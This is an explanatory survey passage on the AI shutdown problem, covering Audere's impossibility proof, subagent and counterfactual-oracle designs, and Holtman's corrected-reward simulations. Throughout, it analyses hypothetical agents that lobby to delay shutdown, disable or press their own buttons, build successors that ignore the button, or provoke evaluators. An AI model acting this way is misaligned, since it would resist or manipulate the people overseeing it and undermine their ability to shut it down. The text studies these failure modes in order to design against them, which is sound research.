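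That lander had learned that stops go with danger and where the supervisor steps in, but not the purpose of landing. Pronovost and colleagues instead start from an earlier policy with some knowledge of the task, and penalise departures from it as well as stops. A lander trained this way completed the task, and the method improved on the starting policy whether supervisors gave more or less information. It works only as well as the earlier policy allows, because a stop does not show what to do instead.

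Overrides can also cause problems after they end. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) simulated a drone flying through traffic, with a supervisor that sometimes takes the controls, which may be a remote pilot or an automatic collision-avoidance system. The drone's information about other aircraft is often late or missing, so its software has a memory that summarises what it has observed. During an override, the memory keeps updating, but from manoeuvres the supervisor chose.

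The risk of a collision was higher after the software got the controls back. The researchers could recover less information about the task from its memory. They suggest that the damage compounds, because the altered memory leads to different actions, which change the flight path and so the next observations. They then built three versions that account for the interruption when updating the memory. The best one had 74% fewer collisions after overrides than the standard design, and flew no worse when nobody interfered.

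These results come from a simplified simulation in which the drone flies at constant speed in a horizontal plane. They concern safety after an override, not whether the software would learn to seek or avoid overrides. Conrad and colleagues note that an onboard collision-avoidance system may detect aircraft missing from the navigation software's data. An override is then evidence of traffic nearby, as a press is evidence of gas. But the researchers attribute the extra collisions to the altered memory, so the improvement doesn't show that the software had learned to treat an override as a warning.

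## A proof that indifference and sound betting conflict

The bad bets so far came from particular designs, but in May 2023 Audere posted a proof on the discussion site LessWrong that no formula can avoid every such bet. According to *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, an agent that never gives up anything to change the probability of a button press must sometimes prefer a worse bet to a better one, unless its preferences are circular. The proof requires only that the agent's actions can affect the chance of a press, so it applies even without a hazard or a mistake about why people press buttons.

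### Two conditions

The proof uses one utility function U (for a shutdown button, this would be U_N) and two conditions on how an agent ranks any two actions a and a′.

- **Sane pure bets.** If P(B | a) = P(B | a′) and E[U | a] > E[U | a′], the agent prefers a to a′. When two actions leave a press equally likely, it takes the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference.** If E[U | a, B] > E[U | a′, B] and E[U | a, no B] > E[U | a′, no B], the agent prefers a to a′. When one action does better given a press and also given no press, it takes that one, whatever the two actions do to the chance of a press.

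Soares and colleagues require that the agent should otherwise maximise U_N, and the first condition is one way to make that precise. The second covers their requirements that the agent should not try to prevent or cause a press. An agent that broke weak indifference would choose an action that did worse both with a press and without one. The action could make up for this only by changing the probability of a press, so the agent would be accepting a worse result in both cases to change that probability.

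Weak indifference is necessary for a well-behaved agent but not sufficient. The compensated agent satisfies it but still builds an arm to press its own button after bad news.

Audere also considers a condition closer to the everyday meaning of indifference. Under this condition, the agent has no preference between two actions that have the same expected utility given a press and the same expected utility given no press. Combined with sane pure bets, this implies weak indifference. Suppose a does better than a′ in both cases, and a third action has the same two expected utilities as a but the same press probability as a′. The agent prefers the third action to a′, because it is a better bet at the same odds, and is indifferent between the third action and a. If its preferences are consistent, it therefore prefers a to a′. One commenter asked how to construct the third action. A given situation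 may not contain one, so the argument works only if the conditions also apply to options that the agent could have been offered.

### Letters to a war

Northland and Southland are at war, and exactly one of them will win. The agent can send a courier to either country with a letter betting on either side. The courier charges a small fee for carrying a bet against the country he visits. He also hates war, so he will try to persuade the king he visits to surrender, and he is eloquent enough that his visit makes that country likely to lose.

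The first letter of each option below is the courier's destination, and the second is the country the agent bets on.

| Option | Chance that Northland wins | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 10% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NS | 10% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | 90% | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| SN | 90% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The designers want the agent to be indifferent to who wins, so a victory plays the part of the press. The two conditions then give four preferences:

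1. The agent prefers NS to NN, because both give Northland a 10% chance and NS has the higher expected utility (sane pure bets).
2. It prefers SS to NS, because SS is better by 0.1 whoever wins (weak indifference).
3. It prefers SN to SS, because both give Northland a 90% chance and SN has the higher expected utility (sane pure bets).
4. It prefers NN to SN, because NN is better by 0.1 whoever wins (weak indifference).

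These preferences form a cycle that starts and ends at NN. The agent breaks one of the conditions whichever of the four letters it sends. If it sends NN or SS, it passes up a better bet at the same odds, and if it sends NS or SN, it pays the courier's fee to change who is likely to win.

The circle is possible because an option can be better in every case and still be worse on average. SS beats NS whoever wins, but its expected utility is 0.7 lower, because it bets on Southland and also makes Southland likely to lose. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

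The exact figures don't matter much. Suppose the prize is 1, the fee is f, and the country that the courier visits wins with probability p. A bet on that country is worth p, and a bet against it is worth 1 − p − f. The circle appears whenever 0 < f < 1 − 2p, which here means any fee below 0.8. Audere notes that a similar problem exists for every utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes.

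A commenter restated the story in terms of shutdown. Northland's victory stands for the agent continuing to run, and Southland's for the agent being shut down. Sending the courier to Northland means looking dangerous, so the evaluators will probably press the button, and sending him to Southland means looking safe. A bet on Northland is an investment in factories and laboratories that are useful only if the agent keeps running. A bet on Southland is cautious work that people can interrupt without losing anything. An agent that sends NN therefore alarms its evaluators and also starts projects that a shutdown would ruin.

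### The compensated agent's paperclips

The compensated agent considers only what happens without a press. If a Southland victory stands for the press, the agent considers only the column for a Northland victory and sends NN. It values this letter at 1.0 but receives 0.1 on average.

The agent in this case had some influence over the result, but Audere gives another example in which it has none. The agent wants as many paperclips as possible to exist a year from now, and it can bet on whether anyone will press its button. The bet is sealed in a container for 364 days, and then a researcher settles it by having paperclips made or destroyed. The compensated agent will accept a bet that adds one paperclip if there is no press and destroys a million if there is one, even when a press is very likely. At the plant, where the chance of a press is 0.108, such a bet would destroy about 108,000 paperclips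 on average.

One commenter suggested changing the condition on bets instead of the agent. Suppose the agent has an "on switch", and its designers care only about what happens while the switch is on. If two actions leave the switch equally likely to be on, the agent would take the one with the higher expected utility given that the switch is on. If a Northland victory means "on", the agent now ranks NN above NS, and the circle disappears. Someone pointed out in reply that this agent would bet at any odds that the switch would be on.

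The commenter accepted this, arguing that an agent with a shutdown button shouldn't plan to secure good outcomes for itself after a press. A further reply gave the example of the agent betting a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press the button. The commenter's argument is reasonable for the agent's own projects, but it is a poor defence of this bet if the million dollars belongs to the owners, who will still need money after they switch the agent off.

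### Setting the result by intervention

Another commenter on Audere's post proposed a design called causal utility mixing. It uses the severed formula, with weights of 1 − w on do(no B) and w on do(B), and the designers choose w based on how worried they initially are about needing to shut the agent down. This is Olah and Taylor's stable-actions rule without the search for a self-consistent weight. The commenter said it handled every counterexample they had met, including the asteroid. They conceded that no utility function seems to represent it, so the agent must be irrational in some way, but given the proof, they leaned towards wanting that irrationality. They didn't know whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite itself.

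Audere's table shows how much utility the agent loses through this irrationality. Let both utility functions equal U, and let w be the weight on a Southland victory. The payoff depends only on the letter and on who wins, so setting the winner by intervention gives the same utilities as the table. The values below follow from these utilities.

| Option | Agent's value | With w = 0.1 | With w = 0.5 | With w = 0.9 | True expected utility |
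|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 1 − w | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NS | w − 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SS | w | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| SN | 0.9 − w | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

NN is always worth 0.1 more to the agent than SN, and SS is always worth 0.1 more than NS. The agent therefore sends NN if w is below one half and SS if it is above, and at exactly one half it can send either. Whatever the weight, it bets on the country that the courier visits and receives 0.1 on average. It could have received 0.8 by sending the courier to the same place with the other letter. The agent therefore satisfies weak indifference here but violates sane pure bets.

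In the war example, the agent's only error is the weight it puts on a Southland victory, whereas at the plant it mispriced hazard tickets even with the right weight on a press. The correct weight on a Southland victory is 0.9 if the courier goes north and 0.1 if he goes south, so no single weight is correct in both cases.

Olah and Taylor's full rule is meant to solve this by requiring w to equal the true probability given the chosen action. In the war, no letter meets that requirement. If the agent plans to send the courier north, w must be 0.9, which makes SS the best letter. If it plans to send him south, w must be 0.1, which makes NN the best.

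*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which sets out the rule formally, therefore lets the agent randomise. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a stable choice exists when mixtures are allowed. Here the stable choice is an even chance of NN and SS. Each country then has a 50% chance of victory, and at w = 0.5 the agent values both letters at 0.5 and the other two at 0.4. No other mixture is stable, because any weight except one half makes the agent strictly prefer one letter. But the mixture's true expected utility is still 0.1, because that is the true expected utility of both NN and SS.

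The comments on that post describe a game with the same gap between the agent's expected score under the rule and its actual score. The agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and copies it, and the agent scores a point only if the two differ. The stable choice is to randomise evenly, which has an expected score of 0.5 under the rule, but the agent never scores.

A longer game has ten steps. At each step, the agent can make a paperclip, shut down, press its button or destroy the button, and a human presses the button once there are eight paperclips. The agent scores a point for every paperclip if nobody presses the button, and a point for every step it spends shut down if somebody does. One commenter calculated that the stable policy is to shut down at once with probability 4/9 and otherwise to make paperclips until the human presses the button. Under the rule, this policy is worth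 about 5.6 points, but it actually earns about 1.1. Making seven paperclips and stopping would earn 7, although an agent that stopped there to avoid a press would be steering the human in the way the rule is meant to prevent.

Randomising helps more if the agent conditions on the result instead of intervening on it. A commenter on Audere's post noticed that NS and SN have the same expected utility, so the agent could toss a coin to choose between them, earning 0.8 on average and leaving the war at even odds. This mixture also does well on the two conditions. If Northland wins, the courier probably went south with a bet on Northland, and if Southland wins, he probably went north with a bet on Southland. The expected utility is 0.8 given either victory. No option can do better in both cases, because its average would then exceed 0.8, the most that any option can earn.

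But the preferences among the four letters still form a circle. Once the coin has selected NS, an agent that satisfies weak indifference prefers SS, so it would have to act against its own preferences to stick to the coin's result.

An agent that sets the winner by intervention wouldn't toss this coin. Under do(Northland wins), the victory is no evidence of where the courier went, so the agent values an even mixture of NS and SN at 0.4 and an even mixture of NN and SS at 0.5. Both mixtures leave the two countries equally likely to win. The agent picks the second, which is actually worth 0.1, over the first, which is worth 0.8, because the intervention removes the effect of the agent's own letter on who wins.

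### Doubts about the conditions

Both expectations in weak indifference are conditional, so they include the evidence a press gives about the world. A severed agent at the plant ignores that evidence and can therefore break the condition. Suppose the neighbour offers it, for 82 pence, a ticket that pays £1 whenever the operator makes the right decision. The operator is right on 83.3% of days with a press and 98.9% of days without one, so buying is better than refusing in both cases. Buying also has no effect on the press. Both conditions therefore favour buying, but the ticket is worth only 81.4 pence under the severed model, so the agent refuses.

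A fairer standard for such an agent would be a version of weak indifference with do(B) and do(no B) in place of the conditional expectations. The agent satisfies that version by design. But the theorem still applies, because the four letters have the same utilities under either version, and the preferences still form a circle.

The commenter who proposed causal utility mixing objected to the other condition, sane pure bets. In the commenter's example, an AI system has the task of raising human intelligence with nanomedicine, and its normal utility is higher the sooner it succeeds. It can either run careful studies with people's cooperation or release a virus that makes people more intelligent but also rewrites their values, so that they love the system and never want to shut it down. The virus works faster, and the chance of a press is close to zero either way, so sane pure bets requires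 the agent to release it.

The objection is right that two actions can give the same probability of a press for very different reasons. One keeps the probability low by giving people no cause for alarm, and the other by making them unable to object. But the proof doesn't need a condition that broad. It uses sane pure bets only to compare NN with NS, and SS with SN. In each pair, the courier makes the same journey and speech, and only the contents of the letter differ. A narrower condition that applied only to such side bets would still produce the circle, without recommending the virus.

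Causal utility mixing also doesn't clearly do better on the commenter's example. Intervening to hold the button up doesn't slow the virus, so the agent would still prefer the virus unless U_S penalized it heavily.

Other readers doubted that designers should want indifference. One thought that a correctable agent should want to be shut down whenever its users want that. Another replied that such an agent, if it also preferred to keep running, would have a reason to influence what its users want, which it could do by being helpful or by misleading them about how helpful it was. A third objected that a shutdown can be evidence of low utility. This is true at the plant, where leaks cause both damage and presses, and the compensation formula does not account for it.

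Thorstad drops half of the requirement in his version of the shutdown problem. Agents must not try to prevent shutdown requests, but they may encourage them, since he doesn't assume that encouraging shutdown is bad when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. If a Southland victory stands for the press, this removes the second of the four preferences, because an agent that chooses NS over SS pays to make a press more likely. The other three form a consistent ranking, with NS first, then NN, SN and SS, so the agent sends NS and earns 0.8.

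This escape has a drawback in the shutdown version of the story. Choosing NS means looking dangerous while doing work that loses nothing in a shutdown, so the agent profits by provoking its evaluators and betting that they will react. Thorstad has real catastrophes in mind, but a rule that allowed those cases but not this one would have to distinguish an honest warning from a staged one.

### Losses that the theorem requires

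The proof rules out an agent that satisfies both conditions in every possible situation, but Audere doesn't conclude that the shutdown problem has no solution, and recommends looking for agents that break one condition in clear and limited ways, with a known bound on the loss. *Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* reaches a similar view from a different formal definition, under which solutions exist but all come from ad hoc constructions. Thornley has proposed agents that lack a preference between histories of different lengths. Leaving options unranked can prevent circular preferences, but an agent in the courier's story still has to send some letter.

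The story also suggests what a bound on the loss might look like. An agent that bets on the country it visits, instead of against it, loses 1 − 2p − f on average. This is less than 1 − 2p, the amount by which the choice of destination changes each country's chance of victory. If the courier were a poor speaker and the country he visited still won 45% of the time, the loss would be less than 0.1. So for bets of this form, an agent that can barely influence its button need not lose much by being indifferent to it.

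The theorem doesn't require the losses the agent made at the plant, where its tickets had no influence on the button. An agent that uses fixed weights of 0.892 and 0.108 but conditions on the press instead of intervening satisfies weak indifference, because an action that does better in both cases also does better in any weighted average of them. As long as the chance of a press stays at 0.108, this agent also prices every ticket correctly, including the one on a hazard and a press. It starts to make bad bets when that chance changes. The designers could correct the weights after changes the agent didn't cause, such as the arrival of a more nervous operator, which would leave only the errors due to the agent's own influence.

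Designers can't simply use this agent, because it could turn the button into an outcome pump, and weak indifference doesn't forbid that. Severing prevents it but makes the agent misprice the hazard tickets. The theorem doesn't show whether one agent could avoid both faults, because neither of its conditions concerns managing the news.

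## Repairs that keep the choice severed

Several researchers have tried to keep the protection that severing gives against tampering while reducing the losses it causes the agent's owners. Their designs cut the causal chain at different places, or confine the cut to one part of the agent, so the resulting agents lose different bets.

### Two subagents that must agree

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2024) splits the agent into two subagents. One plans under do(no B) and maximises normal utility, while the other plans under do(B) and maximises shutdown utility. If either vetoes an action, the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing. The subagents can also bargain and make binding contracts with each other.

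Wentworth and Lorell expect the first contract to be a bet on the button in which the winner gets all later control of the agent. Each subagent plans as if it were certain to win, so each expects to lose nothing by betting. Once the button's state is settled, the winner takes over and the agent pursues the right goal. Until then, the vetoes keep both goals achievable. If the normal subagent wanted to build a successor that could never shut down, the shutdown subagent would veto this because it would expect a worse outcome than from the default action.

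One commenter thought the two subagents could still agree to misuse the button. Suppose three scenarios are equally likely. In the first the operator presses the button, in the second nobody does, and in the third the agent wins a lottery that gives it control of the button. The win is worth 6 to the normal subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent, and everything else is worth nothing. The agent can plan to press the button after a win or to leave it alone. If the subagents conditioned on the button, leaving it alone would raise the normal subagent's expected utility from 0 to 3 and the shutdown subagent's from −3 to 0. Under do(), their expected utilities are 2 and −2 with either plan, so neither gains from leaving it alone.

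The vetoes also stop some bad bets. If the neighbour wants to buy a ticket that pays £1 if the button is pressed, the shutdown subagent expects to lose money at any price below £1, so it vetoes the sale unless it is part of a wider bargain. The same veto would block a sale at 50 pence, even though that sale would earn the owners 39.2 pence on average.

The vetoes don't protect the agent against the hazard tickets, because both subagents put the chance of a leak at 10%. Suppose both value money. The neighbour offers 11 pence for a £1 ticket on a hazard. On days without a press, the ticket is refunded and the neighbour gives the agent a penny. Each subagent expects to gain a penny, so neither vetoes the trade, but the agent loses almost 7 pence a day on average.

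Taylor's objection about bad bets therefore holds despite the vetoes. Wentworth thought this inefficiency might be acceptable. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that acting on false beliefs makes an agent less capable, which the original shutdown problem was supposed to rule out.

Thornley objected that each subagent has to be badly mistaken about the chance of a shutdown at every step. Such mistakes may be hard to arrange and could spread to the subagents' other beliefs. Wentworth agreed. The version for longer tasks requires more of these mistakes, because it has one subagent for each moment when someone might first press the button and another for the case where nobody ever does, and each plans as if its own case were certain. In answer to a related worry, Wentworth said that the false assumption is in the planning machinery, as it is in any agent that plans with do(), rather than in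 the agent's actual beliefs. He added that he hadn't fully worked out how this answer applies to the new design.

Thornley also asked whether the vetoes would rule out long-term investment. A subagent that is certain of a shutdown at the next step has no reason to accept a loss now for a gain later. Wentworth answered that this depends on the shutdown utility, which doesn't have to count the loss. If the default action is to do nothing, the shutdown utility must also rank some other action above it, or the shutdown subagent will veto everything else.

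The design doesn't protect the button or the people who use it either. The shutdown subagent plans as if the button will be pressed whatever happens, so it wouldn't object if the agent removed the button. Both subagents want an accurate signal from the button, because each expects the signal to favour its own side. But Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agent wouldn't particularly care if one of its plans happened to kill the operators.

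### A trader inside the agent

To deal with the bad bets, Wentworth suggested adding a third subagent that uses the original model of the world, in which presses and hazards are correlated. It would have no preference about what the agent does and would only try to make money in the markets where the other subagents bet against each other. Its trades would make the agent's probabilities match the evidence again.

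At the plant, the other subagents might price a ticket that pays £1 if there is both a hazard and a press at 1.08 pence. The trader knows the ticket is worth 9 pence, so it buys until the price reaches 9 pence. If every outside trade has to go through the same market, the neighbour can no longer buy the ticket cheaply. The trader's profit comes from other parts of the same agent, so the owners lose nothing.

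Wentworth said he had no good argument about whether the trader would give the agent a new motive to influence the button. The trader's own holdings could create such a motive. A thousand tickets that each pay £1 if the button is pressed are worth £108 at the plant's usual rate, and £1,000 if a press is certain. A trader that held them and had any say over the agent's actions would gain up to £892 by having the agent provoke the operator into pressing the button.

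Removing its influence over the agent's actions wouldn't solve the problem, because the other subagents may plan with the market prices it has corrected. In the coin example, the agent can build an arm that presses the button after tails. Under the true model, heads has a probability of 1 if the arm is built and the button isn't pressed. A ticket that pays out on heads, and is refunded if the button is pressed, would then rise to its full value. An agent that planned with this price would in effect be conditioning on no press again, and would value the arm at 10 instead of 5.

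The designers could have the agent use the corrected prices for outside trades and keep the severed model for everything else. This would stop its losses to the neighbour and on insurance, but the agent would still buy the containment equipment and decline the vents, because those decisions don't go through the market.

### Hiding answers at random

Severing misleads an agent about presses because operators don't press at random. A different repair is to use a choice that people can randomize, so that the assumption of independence is true.

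The idea comes from work on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle's answer can change the event it is about. Depositors who read a prediction of a bank run may cause one, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy has a reason to make self-fulfilling prophecies. In Armstrong's remedy, the counterfactual oracle, a random event called the erasure sometimes hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process compares the answer with what happened and rewards the oracle only in those cases. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as a twin network, a diagram with one copy of the world where people read the answer and another where nobody does. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the first.

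This resembles Taylor's die, which also rewards an agent only on randomly chosen days, but an erasure doesn't interfere with the button. Suppose the plant's owners ask an oracle each evening about the next day. When the answer is hidden, the operator still presses the button in response to the smell of gas. The oracle therefore learns that a leak and a press occur together on 9% of days, and that a leak is 83.3% likely given a press. It would price every ticket in the earlier examples correctly.

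The oracle's forecasts go wrong when people act on them. If the staff read a warning and tighten the valves, leaks might fall from 10% of days to 4%. The oracle still gives 10%, the rate when nobody reads its answer. Owners who treat this as the chance of a leak after the staff have responded, and buy a ticket for 10 pence that pays £1 if there is a leak, lose 6 pence on average. They can avoid this loss by remembering the condition attached to the forecast.

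The erasure has to be random. If the staff hid the answer only on days when the operator saw no reason to press, the oracle would learn from a sample in which leaks are rare, and would estimate the chance of a leak at about 1.1%. The automatic process must also be able to work out the right reward after an erasure. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) gives the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. Similarly, someone at the plant has to inspect for leaks whenever the answer is erased.

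This repair fails if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would then learn to predict what happens when people read the second one's answer. In the example, it would learn to predict 4%, because the staff would tighten the valves after reading the second oracle's answer, but the owners want to know what would happen if they read neither answer.

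Erasures also deprive people of advice, so designers will want few of them. With few erasures, an oracle that learns only from its rewards has little to learn from. The figures below are for a thousand days at the plant. The last column gives the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) in the leak rate the oracle learns.

| Chance of an erasure | Days without a forecast | Presses on those days | Typical error in the leak rate (percentage points) |
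|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 11 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 500 | 54 | 1.3 |

With one erasure in a hundred days, the typical error is almost as large as the leak rate, and the oracle sees about one press from which to learn what presses mean. Hazards that occur once in a thousand days would probably never show up.

An oracle that already has a good model of the world could manage with fewer erasures, since it needs only a reason to answer honestly. But if erasures are very rare, most rewards may come from tampering. Suppose the chance of a genuine erasure is one in a million, and the chance that someone tampers with the machine to make it pay out a reward is one in a hundred thousand. Ten out of eleven rewards would then come from tampering, and the oracle would do best by giving whatever answer the intruder was likely to favour.

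Owners could try to make presses random in the same way. Suppose that on a share d of days, a lottery with the usual 10.8% chance of a press controls the button instead of the operator. The covariance of hazard and press falls to (1 − d) × 0.0792, and the severed agent's loss on each ticket falls in proportion. To halve the loss, the owners would have to use the lottery on half of all days, which would cut the share of leaks that lead to a press from 90% to about 50%. An oracle's owners can hide an answer without giving up much safety, but a shutdown button is useful because the operator is more likely to press it when there is a leak.

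### Setting people's wishes at random

Another proposal moves the cut one step up the causal chain, from the button to the operator's wish to press it. The agent's utility has two parts:

- whether the button goes down and the agent promptly shuts down, supposing that someone wants to press it
- normal utility, supposing that nobody wants to press it

Both suppositions are interventions, so nothing the agent does can change what people want. The author suggests training the agent to have this attitude. The agent would have a model of physical events and a separate model of people, connected only through people's bodies. Each training scenario would replace the people with either ones who want to press the button or ones who don't, and would reward the agent for shutting down in the first case and working normally in the second. The agent would then behave as if there were a fixed 50% chance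 that it ought to stop, and as if it could find out whether it should only by watching people.

This agent doesn't make the mistake that Taylor first described, because the wish still leads to a push and the push still moves the button. It would pay almost nothing for the ticket that pays out if the operator pushes and the button stays up, while the severed agent would pay 9.6 pence. It also has much less reason to lock the switch room. In the case where it cares about normal work, nobody wants to stop it, so nobody pushes a failed button and then cuts the power. In the case where somebody does want to stop it, it gains from a button that works.

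The agent's model still has no link between the hazard and the operator's wish. The agent would pay 10 pence for the ticket that pays out on a hazard and is refunded if there is a press, though that ticket is worth 1.1 pence. It would watch the operator carefully but pay nothing for the gas alarm, since in its model an alarm can't change what the operator wants.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, objected that the agent's actions don't affect whether people want to stop it during this kind of training, but its actions would affect this afterwards. Soares expected a capable agent to notice the change and conclude that it was no longer in training. Its goal would then depend on a random setting that no longer seemed to exist, and its good behaviour in training would be a poor guide to what it did next. It might, for example, guard itself against shutdown while it waited for the random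 setting to return.

The author replied that a neural network would learn the exception if every training run contained it, even if it didn't fit with the rest of what the network had learned about cause and effect. The author also expected the agent to shut down soon after someone tried to stop it, leaving it little time in unfamiliar conditions, but admitted to having underestimated the objection at first. Soares answered that an intelligent agent wouldn't accept such an exception and would look for the hidden cause, especially as its own goal depended on it. Neither had an experiment to settle this.

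They also disagreed about whether the agent would behave well during training. Soares pointed out that it would want to find out quickly which case it was in, and could do so by frightening people. If they didn't reach for the button, the agent could conclude that nobody was going to stop it. The author proposed letting the wish to stop the agent change at unpredictable times, so that one test wouldn't settle the question. Soares then suggested a version in which a random process determines people's wishes over the agent's whole life, and the agent's goal depends on whether the wish to stop it ever passes a threshold. He couldn't quickly find a fault with this, but the author did. Over an unlimited series of random changes, the wish would almost certainly pass the threshold at some point, so the agent would press its own button at once.

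Soares compared the design with an older one, in which the agent switches to its shutdown goal when the button is pressed but doesn't treat the press as evidence about whether it should stop. The newer agent treats the press as evidence, so it has a reason to keep the button working, but it assumes its own actions can't influence whether the button is pressed. This makes its model of the world less accurate and more fragile than the older agent's.

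He also saw that people could take the agent's money by betting on whether it would provoke them. In the formula above, only normal utility can count money, and it is calculated as if nobody wants to press. Suppose people would try to stop the agent 99 times in 100 if it did something frightening. A ticket that pays £1 if the agent does the frightening thing and nobody tries to stop it is worth a penny, but the agent would pay up to a pound for it. In a similar case he gave, the agent accepts $100,000 to do something very unsafe because it sees no added risk of a shutdown. Here the unsafe act is a greater danger to the owners than the money.

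The author defended the false assumption as deliberate. The training process that selects the agent's behaviour uses a true account of what the designers want, and the agent's assumption is a means of achieving it. The author worried more that the agent could build a second machine to carry on its normal work, since the formula rewards only the first machine's shutdown. Preventing this would require a way to measure and limit the agent's wider effects.

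### Accurate predictions and a corrected reward

An agent might instead model button presses accurately and misjudge only what a press will do to its own goal. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) develops such a design and tests it in a simulated car factory. At each step, the agent can make ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. Petrol cars earn 2 units each until people press a button, and lose 2 units each afterwards. Electric cars always earn 1 unit each. The agent can also make nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

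People would normally press the button at the end of the sixth step. An agent with no correction lobbies to delay them, and if its lobbying is powerful enough, it puts off the press for all 25 steps of the simulation. Holtman adds a correction at the moment of the press:

f = (value of carrying on with the normal reward) − (value of carrying on with the shutdown reward)

The agent calculates both values from the actual state of the world at that moment. With the correction, it never lobbies, and the press comes at the end of the sixth step no matter how powerful its lobbying could be.

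Holtman also compensates the agent, but where the formula of Soares and colleagues gave the same amount after every press, Holtman's amount depends on what has happened. The device that calculated Bob's compensation from his position on the way to Tower Bridge worked the same way. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the compensation takes the tails into account, so the agent gains nothing from the arm.

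Holtman proves that, under certain conditions, the corrected agent acts before a press exactly like an agent that has only the normal reward. It therefore treats a press as an ordinary physical event, which it can predict and connect with its causes. Suppose the normal reward counts money, and the agent sells the neighbour a ticket that pays £1 if there is both a hazard and a press. If the neighbour collects, the agent has £1 less in the state from which it calculates its compensation, so it weighs the loss by its true probability. It would charge the fair price of 9 pence.

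But a bet on the button now gives the agent a reason to interfere with it. In one set of simulations, Holtman gave the agent one action that presses the button and another that disables it, both of which also change how many cars it makes in that step. When the side effect lowered production by 1%, the agent left the button alone. When production stayed the same, the agent was indifferent, and when production rose by 1%, it either pressed the button or disabled it. A ticket that pays out if the button is pressed can give the agent the same incentive. This agent meets the sane betting condition in Audere's proof but not the indifference condition.

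Holtman's answer is to make interference difficult. For instance, a control centre could regularly send the agent a signed message that permits it to continue, and the agent would treat a missing message as a press of its stop button. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre. This works unless someone offers the agent a bet worth more to it than the resources either attack would take.

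The agent now makes errors about its own future. It knows exactly when the press will come, but it invests as if it will keep making petrol cars forever. In one simulation, it gives up the last step of production before the press to build a better petrol line that it never uses. In another, it declines an improvement that would let it make 15 electric cars per step instead of 10, although it will make electric cars for most of its life.

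At the plant, such an agent would expect to keep running through every leak. It would value the containment equipment at 10 units a day, when the true figure is 1, and it would see no value in the vents. It would also pay up to £1,000 a day to insure against leaks that don't lead to a shutdown, although those leaks produce claims of only £100 a day. But after a press it maximises the shutdown reward with accurate beliefs, so it would stop at once.

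Holtman repairs some of this by adding a large penalty that applies whenever an agent pursuing the shutdown reward could no longer earn a minimum amount with the agent's equipment. In the factory, a fault will disable electric production at the tenth step unless the agent prevents it earlier, which means giving up one car. The agent prevents the fault only if the designers include the penalty. For the vents, the designers would have to set a minimum that the plant can't reach without vents.

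Outsiders can also attack the correction. In another simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the correction from its reward function. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 units for changing its reward function, it refuses any offer of up to 5,000 cars. But Holtman notes that such a high penalty makes threats effective. Someone who threatened to change the function unless the agent handed over two cars would get them, even if the threat were barely credible.

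Wentworth, after spending about an hour with the paper, thought the design basically didn't work. Until the button is pressed, the agent acts as if it will pursue the normal reward forever, so he expected it to build successors that ignore the button. A defender of the paper pointed to a simulation in which the agent could build a second petrol line with or without a stop function, at the same price. The basic version of the agent was indifferent between the two, and the version with the penalty chose the line that could stop.

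Wentworth replied with his own case, in which the agent builds one of two machines at the start and then has nothing more to do. One machine makes petrol cars for ever, and the other switches to electric cars if the button is pressed. He claimed that the agent would prefer the first machine.

Both seem to be right about their own case. In Holtman's simulation, the second line stops when the main agent sends it a signal. The compensation is calculated as if the main agent keeps its normal goal and never sends the signal, so the two lines are worth the same. Wentworth's second machine responds to the button directly. The button is still physically pressed in the compensation calculation, so this machine switches to electric cars and earns 1 unit per car instead of 2. The basic agent therefore builds the machine that ignores the button. The penalty should reverse this choice, because a machine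 that makes petrol cars for ever can only lose shutdown reward. Wentworth was less confident about the version with the penalty. But the penalty has gaps. For example, a machine that makes only petrol engines escapes it because the shutdown reward counts finished cars.

Wentworth also complains that the design assumes the agent can observe the whole state of the world, and this complaint matters more for hazards. If the agent can see a gas leak, it learns nothing new from a press, and the problem at the plant doesn't arise. If only the operator can smell the gas, the agent has to estimate what carrying on would have been worth. An estimate that ignores the reason for the press will be too high after most presses, and the agent will gain from a press whenever there is a leak it can't see. To get the payment right, the agent has to treat the press as evidence of a leak.

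### A separate world for planning

The agents in the severed designs can know the truth about presses, but it isn't always clear from their formulas which part of the agent holds that knowledge. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, explicitly separates what the agent learns about the real world from the model it plans with. A machine-learning system supplies the material for this second model, the planning world, which the designers deliberately make different from the real one. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and then performs it in the real world. Holtman uses this method to build a stop button, an interlock that halts the agent before it can rapidly increase its own intelligence, and a terminal through which people can revise its goals without giving it a reason to manipulate them.

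The separation answers part of Thornley's worry, because the false assumption about presses can stay in the planning world while the system keeps learning from a model without it. If the plant's agent worked this way, its owners could read the 83.3% figure from the accurate model whenever they needed it.

Holtman also constructs a counterfactual oracle by the same method. The erasures can then be confined to the planning world, so people always get an answer. But the oracle's accuracy depends on how well the model predicts what would have happened had the forecast stayed hidden, and without real erasures nobody tests those predictions.

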